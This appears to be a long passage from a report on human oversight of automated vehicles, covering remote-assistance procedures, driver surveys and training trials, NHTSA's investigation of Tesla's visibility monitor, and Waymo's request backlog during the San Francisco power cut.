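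Waymo instructs assistants to escalate if the connection becomes too slow. The letters contain much less about when assistants should escalate if they are unsure of the answer. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long it takes to resolve a request. Timing responses is understandable when a stopped car may be blocking traffic, but it also rewards quick answers to questions that need more careful thought.

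May Mobility's record-keeping is the most useful for learning from mistakes. The company logs every proposal an assistant makes, records the assistant's screen, and turns badly handled sessions into training simulations. The screen recording shows what the assistant could see when making each choice, which a log of commands alone would not.

Public rules are starting to cover some of this. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces licensing, permit and training requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. Under the same rules, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. They must also direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an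 official message, according to The Robot Report. These limits apply to requests from people outside the company, and there is no equivalent limit for requests from the company's own vehicles.

In July 2026, the US federal road safety regulator opened a consultation on its first new guidance for automated vehicles since 2017. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists remote assistance among its subjects.

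### An illustrative procedure

The table below is an illustration, not a procedure that any company uses. In it, the driver is in a Level 3 car, and the remote assistant supports a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel.

| Monitor output | Driver | Remote assistant | When automation may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching an ODD limit | Look at the road and take over before the limit. Without a response, the car stops before reaching it. | Approve a new route or a place to stop. Without an answer, the car stops before the limit. | When the car is clear of the limit and every condition has held for 60 s |
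| Outside the ODD | Look at the road, take the wheel and slow down. Without a response within 10 s, the car brakes to a stop. | Check where the car has stopped. Approve only a short move to a safer place, or send help. | When every condition has held for 60 s |
| Low confidence inside the ODD | Depends on which output is doubtful. | Answer only if the video clearly shows the answer. Otherwise keep the car stopped and ask a supervisor. | When an independent source has confirmed the output |
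| Monitor failed | Take over within 10 s, even if the car seems to be driving well. | Tell the car to stop at the next safe place and send someone to it. | After a repair or a successful self-test, and not on the same trip |

The 10 s comes from UN Regulation 157. The 60 s is a guess, intended to stop the automation from switching on and off at the edge of its domain. In every case, the system should record the time of the alert, the monitor's reading, what the operator saw and did, and why the automation resumed.

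After a monitor fails, any later problem will be a silent failure, so neither the driver nor the assistant can rely on the absence of alerts. This matters even though the car can drive perfectly well without the monitor, which may make its failure seem less urgent than an ODD exit.

### Low confidence inside the domain

Three of the four rows have a clear first action for the driver. The fourth, low confidence inside the ODD, does not, because nothing is wrong with the road or the weather and the right action depends on what the system may have got wrong.

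No single instruction is right for every low-confidence alert in the motorway car, because the right response depends on what is uncertain. If it is unclear whether a pale shape ahead is sky or an overturned trailer, the driver should brake. If the uncertainty is about how fast a lorry is approaching from behind, braking could cause a crash. If it is about the position of the lane lines, the driver should take over the steering but need not change speed. If it is about whether a sign reads 60 or 80, asking the driver to take over would be an overreaction.

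Unlike a driver who sees a "low confidence" alert, a pilot with unreliable airspeed knows which reading is in doubt and has settings that are safe whatever the true airspeed is.

Remote assistants face the same difficulty. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that came towards a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, one morning in January 2026. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car correctly stopped. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

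The companies' main safeguard is that the vehicle can reject bad advice. Markey's office rightly argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this safeguard, although it does work for some kinds of advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. The car in Austin had much less basis for rejecting the advice it received, because it had requested help with something it could not determine itself.

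Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence could explain the mistake. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the main cause. The car was stationary and the stop arms were still out when it drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made no difference, though poor video might have. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

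A better procedure would account for the consequences of each mistake. Wrongly answering "no" put children at risk, whereas a mistaken "yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. The assistant should therefore be able to answer "unclear", and the car should stay where it is until someone can see that the signals are off. For such questions, the company could also require a second assistant to agree before the car moves.

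An alert to a driver should name the doubtful output and an action that doesn't depend on it, such as "Lane lines unclear, take the wheel". When the monitor cannot identify which output is doubtful, the best general response is probably for the car to leave a larger gap ahead, avoid sudden braking and ask the driver to watch the road, then request a takeover if the doubt persists. This would give the driver a chance to see a hazard the system has missed, such as a trailer, but it would also use up some of the time needed to avoid it.

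## What operators know about system limits and what training changes

Operators need to know a procedure and recognise when to use it. Surveys suggest that many drivers have a fair idea of where their car's automation works but a poor idea of what they must do while it is on. Training can improve both, though researchers have mostly tested it in simulators and soon after the lesson.

### What regular users believe

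In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, surveyed 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports the answers. General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving in some conditions, while the versions of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot in the survey required hands on the wheel. All three require the driver to watch the road.

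| Share of users who | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Think it safe to look away for more than a few seconds with the system on | 76% | 27% | 36% |
| Think the same with the system off | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| Have had to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |

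IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes the users in the first row as comfortable treating their vehicles as "fully self-driving", and the IIHS president concludes that early adopters poorly understand the technology's limits. That conclusion is slightly too broad, because most of these drivers had particular roads in mind. Of the Super Cruise users who were comfortable not watching, 95 per cent named free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways, and only 5 per cent included bad weather. They roughly understood the ODD but were wrong about who was responsible for monitoring it.

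Autopilot users had a looser idea of the domain. Of those who were comfortable not watching, 43 per cent were comfortable doing so on slow local roads. This group made up about 18 per cent of all Autopilot users in the survey.

Many users also did not know why their system had stopped working. Super Cruise and Autopilot temporarily lock out drivers who ignore reminders to pay attention. About four in ten users of these systems said theirs had at some point switched off and would not restart during a drive, and roughly a third of those did not say they knew the reason. Mueller and colleagues intended the question to cover only penalties for inattention, but 20 people described other causes, such as bad weather or unclear lane lines at roadworks. Drivers can evidently confuse a penalty with an ODD exit. If they mistake an exit at roadworks for a penalty, they may decide to keep a hand on the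 wheel next time rather than learn to expect trouble at roadworks.

### What self-report can show

Surveys reveal beliefs well but are much less reliable for measuring behaviour. In the IIHS survey, 10 per cent of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system on, but 6 per cent said they did so with it off. Presumably some of them misread the question or answered carelessly. The small percentages for extreme behaviour are therefore the least reliable figures in the survey, while a few careless answers are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 76 and 9 per cent.

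Opinions can also conflict with reported habits. More than half of each group called attention reminders extremely helpful. Yet among Super Cruise users who had received a reminder while doing something else, only 7 per cent said they did such things less often afterwards, and 10 per cent said more often. For Autopilot users, the figures were 36 per cent and 19 per cent.

The survey also cannot show that hands-free design caused Super Cruise users' confidence. These users were older than the Autopilot users, and most answered by phone, while most Autopilot users answered online. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the system from differences between its customers and those of other systems. Their sample also excludes people who tried the automation and stopped using it.

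Questions with right answers measure knowledge better. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later survey that showed owners a video of a driver steering gently, to test whether they understood how their own car would respond. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver does this, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop keeping the car in its lane. Similar clips of fog, cones or faded lines would test knowledge of an ODD much more directly than a question about comfort.

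*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) analyses interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. It uses only the answers to open-ended questions, to find reasons that people don't mention until they explain themselves. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) asked Tesla users where they had learned to use the system, with options ranging from the driver's manual to YouTube, and asked them to respond to the statement that the current Autopilot makes driving autonomous.

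Two newer studies look at experienced owners. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving, and *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) asked 16 owners about their "folk theories", their own explanations of how the car makes decisions. These theories matter at the edge of an ODD. For example, how a driver responds to fog will depend on whether they think the car slows for it.

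These samples are a poor guide to ordinary owners, though. Both studies recruited partly through social media and required at least six months of use, and one of the 17 Full Self-Driving users was a YouTuber. These participants may know more about the system's limits than most owners, or trust it more. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* describes its participants' systems as Levels 2 to 3, but those it names are all Level 2, so it provides little evidence about owners whose cars allow them to look away from the road.

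There is even less evidence on professional operators. The companies that answered Senator Markey described how they train remote assistants, but those descriptions do not show what the assistants understand about the vehicle's limits after training. Independent interviews with assistants and safety drivers could provide that evidence, particularly if their employers could not see the answers.

### Training trials with drivers

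Training drivers to take over seems to work, at least in a simulator. In *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, 113 people received either simple or more elaborate training for a simulated automated car, then had to resume control in staged emergencies. Training shortened their response times and reduced how often they used the pedals. The group with elaborate training also used the pedals less in later failures than in the first, which suggests that they were still learning during the test. Doing another task slowed people's responses but did not significantly affect their use of the pedals.

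The trial attributes the improvement to practice combined with an explanation of the system's logic. An earlier experiment, *Fully automated driving* (2016), also concluded that drivers should learn how the automation works, and suggested using its practice format when someone gets an automated car.

Putting every buyer in a simulator would be expensive, so several trials have compared cheaper formats. *How does training effect users' attitudes and skills* (Ebnali Harari, Hulme and colleagues) studied simulator and video training. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (Ebnali, 2020) compared video, virtual reality at two levels of realism, and a control group. *Is text-based user manual enough?* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023) tested written, video and interactive guides. The written-guide group scored lower on strategic knowledge than the other two groups, and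 lower on procedural knowledge than the video group, but only the interactive guide improved takeovers. A quiz at the dealership would therefore be a weak check on whether a buyer can take over safely.

Written manuals still have some value. *User Education in Automated Driving* tested an owner's manual and an interactive tutorial against basic information about the system, and found that both helped drivers understand and use the automation. However, the participants were asked to read the manual, and drivers outside an experiment may not read it. In a related experiment, education helped drivers switch from manual driving to Level 2 or Level 3, but had no comparable effect on switches between the two automated levels. This gap is worrying because a DRIVE PILOT driver can move from Level 3 to Level 2 by pressing a button.

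*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* reports the trial that comes closest to testing knowledge of an ODD. Participants had to use the automation when they thought it was safe and switch it off otherwise. A digital tutor taught one group during their first simulated drive, while the control group had only read a brochure. Drivers with the tutor used the automation correctly more often and performed better takeovers. Teaching people to judge the conditions for themselves is especially useful at Level 2, where the car may not alert them.

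Training can also teach operators a routine for taking over control. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) developed one called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover") and compared it with studying an operating manual.

| Average after the car asked the driver to take over | CHAT training | Operating manual |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first glance at the road | 7.3 s | 21 s |
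| Time spent on further glances at the other task | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |

The difference is large, although RAC Foundation's *Driver training for future automated vehicles* (2020) overstates it. The report says that the manual group took "almost 10 times longer" to give driving their full attention, but its figures, 11.2 s and 1.8 s, differ by a factor of about six. Times this long also suggest that drivers felt no need to hurry. In a car that begins to stop after 10 s, the average driver in the manual group would not yet have looked up.

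### Rehearsed emergencies and surprises

Airline pilots train for emergencies far more than drivers do, but much of their practice is predictable. Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator to find out how much this matters. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

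*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* summarises the experiment, in which the emergencies were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots also took longer to respond when the event surprised them. They had just handled the standard versions well, so a simple lack of skill cannot explain the errors. They lacked practice in recognising the emergency, which a drill does not provide when everyone knows what is coming.

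Startle may make recognition even harder. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who were more severely startled by simulated events processed information more slowly. In a study of the problem, EASA warns that startled pilots may drop a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

A simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether less predictable training helps. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about 30 minutes in a light twin-engined aircraft that most of them did not know well. Ten knew in advance what would fail, and the failures repeated in the same way. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, at different moments and in different winds, and they learned what each failure had been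 after their first attempt at it.

All 20 then took off from an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust, so the pilots had to land either fast or with little throttle, a solution nobody had taught them.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
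|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s (difference not significant) |
| Pilots' average rating of their own understanding, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Varied practice made the pilots better at working out what to do after identifying the failure, but no faster at identifying it. Three pilots in the predictable group added throttle as they lost control of the aircraft's roll, which made the problem worse. With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a difference of nine landings to two is unlikely to be due to chance.

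The same pilots also faced a failure that neither group had practised, in which the airspeed display drifted steadily below the true speed. Those who identified it took about two minutes on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Varied practice with engines and rudders evidently did not make pilots noticeably better at spotting a false reading. This suggests that operators of machine-learning systems need practice with wrong outputs as well as with changes in conditions, and that training on fog would not prepare a driver for a car that labels an overturned trailer as sky.

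Realistic practice can have drawbacks too. In another simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised continuing past the stall alarm before recovering, while 20 others practised recovering immediately from a paused stall. The first group later recognised the cues of a stall better, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But in a surprise test they felt more time pressure and lowered the nose less aggressively. Experiencing the whole event may improve trainees' recognition but weaken the trained response, so a course probably needs both kinds of exercise.

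### What researchers have hardly tested

The Delft pilots took their surprise test shortly after practising, and none of the driver trials above reports testing drivers after months without practice. A Level 3 owner might get their first urgent takeover request months after taking a course.

Older research on pilots gives some idea of what might happen in between. *Retention of Manual Flying Skills* (Casner, 2014) describes an experiment, published by Mengelkoch and colleagues in 1971, in which well-learned skills held up surprisingly well after four months of inactivity, but pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. In Casner's study, cognitive skills include recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remain and recognising abnormal situations, all of which a driver needs when responding to an alert. If drivers are like pilots in this respect, an owner will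 remember how to steer and brake but may forget what a yellow light means.

Waymo's six-monthly requalification for remote assistants is easier to defend than a single lesson for car owners, because assistants answer requests throughout their shifts. Owners would benefit more from short refreshers in the car, perhaps before a long motorway trip, but nobody knows how often they would need them.

Evidence from real roads is also lacking, since most of these trials used simulators. A course could improve responses in a simulator but do much less for someone who has driven for weeks without an alert.

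None of these trials tested whether people can learn to interpret a confidence value. Experience alone is unlikely to teach them. Suppose a car displays 90 per cent confidence in an important output once a month, and the driver can always find out whether it was right. After a year, a well-calibrated car would have been right about 11 times out of 12, and an overconfident car that was right only 80 per cent of the time would have been right about 10 times. No driver could tell the two cars apart from that record, and on a real road the driver often wouldn't find out whether the output was right.

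Training could supply this experience by showing people hundreds of outputs with their confidence values and then revealing the answers. It would also have to teach them what each value refers to. A value of "95 per cent" could describe one label in one camera image, and a driver who took it as the chance of getting through the next minute safely would badly misjudge the risk. A fair test of the training would compare trained and untrained people on whether they respond differently to high and low values, and repeat the comparison months later.

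### Whether training can make up for a late alert

Engineers sometimes object that training does not help if the alert comes too late. This is true of the monitor in the earlier fog example, which alerted the driver only once the car was in the fog, when even an instant response could not have kept it out.

Training can help more when the lead time is short but positive. About half of the drivers who had been reading in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator would have needed more than the 6 s that the better monitor gave before the fog. If training made all the drivers who had been reading 1 s faster, the average gain between a first and a second takeover in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, about 31 per cent of them would still be late by the same log-normal estimate. The 95th percentile of their takeover times would fall from 9.8 s to 8.8 s, still well beyond the 6 s available. This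 estimate is generous, because those drivers had already had plenty of practice during the experiment.

A monitor that detected the fog at 225 m instead of 200 m would also give each driver an extra second at 25 m/s. Drivers would get that second whether or not they had taken the course, and the benefit would not fade over the summer. Slowing the car earlier would help in the same way. A manufacturer that can do either should do so before relying on training for the extra time.

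Training can change more than response time, so an objection based on response time alone goes too far. Fewer unnecessary pedal movements and better steering could make a late takeover less dangerous. Drivers who know their car's limits can also act before any alert. The digital tutor taught people to switch the automation off when conditions were unsuitable, and a driver who sees fog in the forecast can do the same. This knowledge cannot help with a wrong output on a clear day, such as the mislabelled trailer, unless the driver is watching the road.

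## What records of deployed vehicles show

On public roads, an alert's lead time depends on the monitor, whereas in takeover experiments researchers choose it and nearly always leave enough time to act. The evidence from public roads is mostly crash reports, test logs and companies' own accounts. The most detailed public record of a monitor that may warn too late comes from an investigation of Tesla by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

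### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. Tesla's cars once used radar as well as cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Under J3016, a Level 2 system need not monitor its own limits, but drivers who have such a monitor may come to rely on it.

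NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 in October 2024. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The number of crashes had risen from four to nine and the estimated number of cars from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, while the number of deaths remained at one. The alleged defect had also changed from a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility to a more specific one, the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The new allegation is easier to test, because a Level 2 system may leave the reaction to the driver. NHTSA has not found that the defect exists.

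In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In other crashes found in Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitoring failures and the missed vehicles may well have a common cause. If the monitor uses the same cameras as the driving software, glare that hides a car can also impair the monitor.

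Radar would not share that weakness. Tesla gave NHTSA a document called "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has since asked for everything related to it. The document isn't public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim because an earlier alert can change a crash without preventing it, and it implies that the update would not have affected the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's concerns cover the monitor before and after the update.

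The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents. The number of injuries is unclear too, because NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injury.

These crashes cannot show how often the monitor works. Drives with a timely alert usually do not end in a crash, so most crashes in any collection will involve late alerts. Suppose one monitor alerts drivers in time on 9,900 of 10,000 drives into fog or glare, and another does so on 5,000. If the second monitor's drivers watch the road more closely, each group of drivers could have nine crashes, all with a late alert or no alert. The Tesla cases are better evidence of how the monitor may fail. Glare and fog are ordinary conditions that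 its designers should have expected.

### The intervals that NHTSA requested

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, in which it divided the time before a handover into intervals and asked for each one, by type and severity of condition. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each interval would reveal.

| Interval | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| From when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it | How quickly the monitor detects the condition |
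| From recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | How long the decision rule waits |
| From first detection until the alert | How much of the driver's time a filter or a high threshold uses up |
| From the alert until the system disengages | How long the system keeps driving while the driver prepares |

The first and third intervals together give the delay between the obscurity coming into view and the alert. (The second overlaps with the third and fourth, so adding all four would count some time twice.)

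Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a dust cloud comes into view 240 m ahead. A lorry has stopped 60 m inside the cloud, so it is 300 m, or 10 s, away. The system takes 5 s to recognise the dust and another 2 s to alert the driver, by which time the lorry is 90 m ahead. A driver who reacts in 1.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 m to stop, and hits the lorry at 16 m/s. If the alert had come as soon as the system recognised the dust, the same driver would have stopped about 40 m short of the lorry.

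A crash report that recorded only "alert given before impact" would not show whether the monitor was slow to detect the problem or the alert was slow to follow. A slow monitor needs better detection, whereas a slow alert might need only a different setting.

NHTSA also asked for details of every crash in reduced visibility, including the number of visibility alerts during the drive and the time between the last one and the crash. Tesla must sort the alerts into those the driver could see, those the driver could also hear, and those that did not reach the driver. The last category can help distinguish a monitor that failed to detect the glare from one that detected it but did not warn the driver.

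In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, choices that affect how drivers respond. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on safety. The change looks unwise given the simulator experiments, where a chime seemed to account for most of the benefit of an early warning. It would be easier to defend if the alert had often been false.

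NHTSA asked Tesla for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, counts of the monitor's correct and incorrect detections, and any changes meant to reduce false alarms and the unnecessary braking they cause. The answers could help engineers tell whether Tesla reduced false alarms by accepting more missed detections.

The request covers only crashes in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 s before the crash. That window seems too short, because drivers' steering in the Leeds simulator took 35 to 40 s to settle after the automation switched off. A driver could take over in fog, struggle for 20 s and crash, and the request would not cover the crash.

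### Tesla's answer

Tesla says FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. The owner's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. These requirements fit the definition of Level 2.

NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asked Tesla whether 15 public claims are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions", which would give a driver who believed him no reason to expect an ODD exit.

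NHTSA had complained about such posts before. In Automotive Report's *US agency says Tesla’s public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, an NHTSA official warns that the posts may encourage people to treat FSD as a chauffeur.

Tesla's technical defence is largely secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked answers confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors would benefit from them and that others could use them to smear its brand. Another reply, in 2025, has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla has said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates glare problems, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that claim.

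Tesla's answers to the July request were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, the press had reported no recall, no end to the investigation and no public version of the answers, so the defect remains an allegation.

NHTSA has raised the same problem for Tesla's robotaxis. In a 2025 letter, it asked how they would respond if visibility fell during a ride, and whether they would respond differently if visibility had been low from the start (FOX 7 Austin, *Tesla's Austin 'Robotaxi' plan raises questions from U.S. safety agency*).

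### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They sent so many of these requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and the delays contributed to congestion.

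Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing during a power outage in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in batches.

Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars failed to detect the problem, and in principle they could handle a dark signal. They requested help because they were uncertain while still within their operational design domain. Each request was reasonable on its own, but remote assistants share the requests from a whole fleet, whereas a driver responds to alerts from one car.

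Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how many assistants were on duty, so these figures are invented. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each sends one request for help an hour on an ordinary day, and an assistant takes 30 s to answer each request. The fleet sends about 8 requests a minute, which would keep four assistants busy on average. The company employs 10, who can answer 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, about 1 per cent will have to wait.

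Then the power goes out everywhere the fleet operates. Each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in five, or once every 10 minutes. The 500 cars now send 50 requests a minute. The assistants can answer only 20, so the queue starts to grow by 30 cars a minute.

It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting at a junction sends no new requests. If *N* is the number of cars, *r* the rate at which each moving car asks for help and *C* the number of requests that the assistants can answer per minute, the queue levels off when

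*r* (*N* − *q*) = *C*,

where *q* is the number of cars waiting. Here *r* is 0.1 a minute, so *q* is 300. Three-fifths of the fleet stands still, and each car waits 15 minutes for an answer.

The company could not predict this surge in requests from average demand. If the power cut lasted six hours and every car kept sending requests at the initial rate, the extra requests would raise the fleet's total for the year by about 0.3 per cent, assuming the fleet ran around the clock.

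A larger fleet could fare worse in a power cut. When cars request help independently, the requests even out as the fleet grows, so the company can give the same ordinary service with fewer assistants per car. A power cut affects all the cars at once, so their requests no longer even out.

| | 500 cars | 5,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants needed for about 1% of requests to wait on an ordinary day | 10 | 58 |
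| Cars per assistant | 50 | 86 |
| Requests the assistants can answer per minute | 20 | 116 |
| Requests per minute when the power goes out | 50 | 500 |
| Cars waiting once the queue levels off | 300 (60%) | 3,840 (77%) |
| Wait for an answer | 15 min | 33 min |

Real cars may do better than this, since Waymo's often resolve the question themselves while they wait, but they may also do worse because they can block each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, describes robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. Answering requests in order of arrival won't help if the first car to get an answer is boxed in by one that is still waiting, so somebody may have to manage the cars as a group.

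Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Its main remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If cars in the invented fleet of 500 sent requests at one dark signal in twenty instead of one in five, requests would fall to 12.5 a minute, which 10 assistants could answer. The old rate would require at least 25. The remedy is therefore sensible, but cars will cross more junctions without a human check when the lights are out and police may be directing traffic.

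In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He is right that a power cut is a mild version of the problem. An earthquake could also block roads and cut the data connection, and then even a large reserve of assistants would be of little use. California's 2026 rules still set no time limit for a company to answer requests from its own cars.

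### Disengagement reports and crash reports

Investigations cover a few events in depth. For larger numbers, people often turn to California's disengagement reports and NHTSA's crash database.

California's 2014 testing rules introduced disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated vehicles on the state's roads report each time a failure or a safety concern ends automated driving. The reports give the distance each vehicle drove, the type of road, a short description of the cause, and whether the system or a person ended the automated driving. They do not cover customers driving Level 2 cars such as Tesla's.

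A disengagement initiated by the system is the closest thing to a successful alert in these records. Early reports included the safety driver's response time, including Google's average of 0.84 s, but later reports omit it. Neither the early nor the later reports give the lead time, so a reader can't tell whether a driver took over with ten seconds to spare or half a second.

Distance per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank companies, because it depends on when safety drivers intervene and which roads the cars are tested on. Suppose one company tells its safety drivers to override the car at the first doubt, and they do so 50 times in 100,000 km. A second company's drivers wait to see what the car will do, override it 10 times in the same distance and narrowly avoid a crash in one of those cases. The second company would score five times better, although the first has the safer procedure.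 A company that moves on to harder streets will also probably report more disengagements, even if its software is improving.

NHTSA's database comes from its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system or a Level 2 system is engaged, or within 30 s of its use. NHTSA learned of the first four FSD crashes through these reports, which are better suited to identifying crashes than to comparing companies. They record the place, weather, light, speed and severity of a crash, but not how far the company's other vehicles drove without crashing, the alerts that prevented a crash, or the time between an alert and an impact. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for mileage and alert times separately.

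Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold some of the most useful information, including the description of the crash, the software version and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons in two fatal cases in which its cars had been stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged.

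Without vehicle data, it may be unclear whether the automation was on during a crash. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed this when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the crash.

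Differences in how companies learn of crashes distort the comparison further. A company whose cars automatically transmit data after a collision will learn of minor crashes that another company hears about only if a customer complains, so the first company will appear to have more crashes. Tesla's labelling problems could make its own total appear lower.

| Record | Distance driven | Alerts that worked | Lead time |
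|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Yes | Partly, as disengagements that the system initiated | No |
| NHTSA's crash reports | No | No | No |
| NHTSA's July 2026 request to Tesla | Yes, by month and driving mode | Only on drives that ended in a crash | Time from the last alert to the crash |
| Waymo's account of the power cut | No | No; it gives dark signals crossed, not requests answered | No |

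Even complete answers from Tesla would therefore not show how often drivers get a useful warning. Measuring that would require a log of every visibility alert, including those on uneventful drives, and a sample of drives on which the cameras were impaired but no alert came. Tesla could log the alerts automatically. The sample would be harder to collect because somebody would have to find cases of poor visibility that the monitor missed, perhaps by checking recorded video against weather reports and the position of the sun.

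## What accident investigations show

Crash databases rarely record when an alert came or what the operator did next. Accident investigators can often establish both because they recover the recorders, interview witnesses and question the manufacturer about its design. Their reports on a cruise ship, an airliner, a test car and two privately owned cars trace the sequence from a change in conditions to the operator's response, and the failure did not always occur at the same point.

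### The Royal Majesty, 1995

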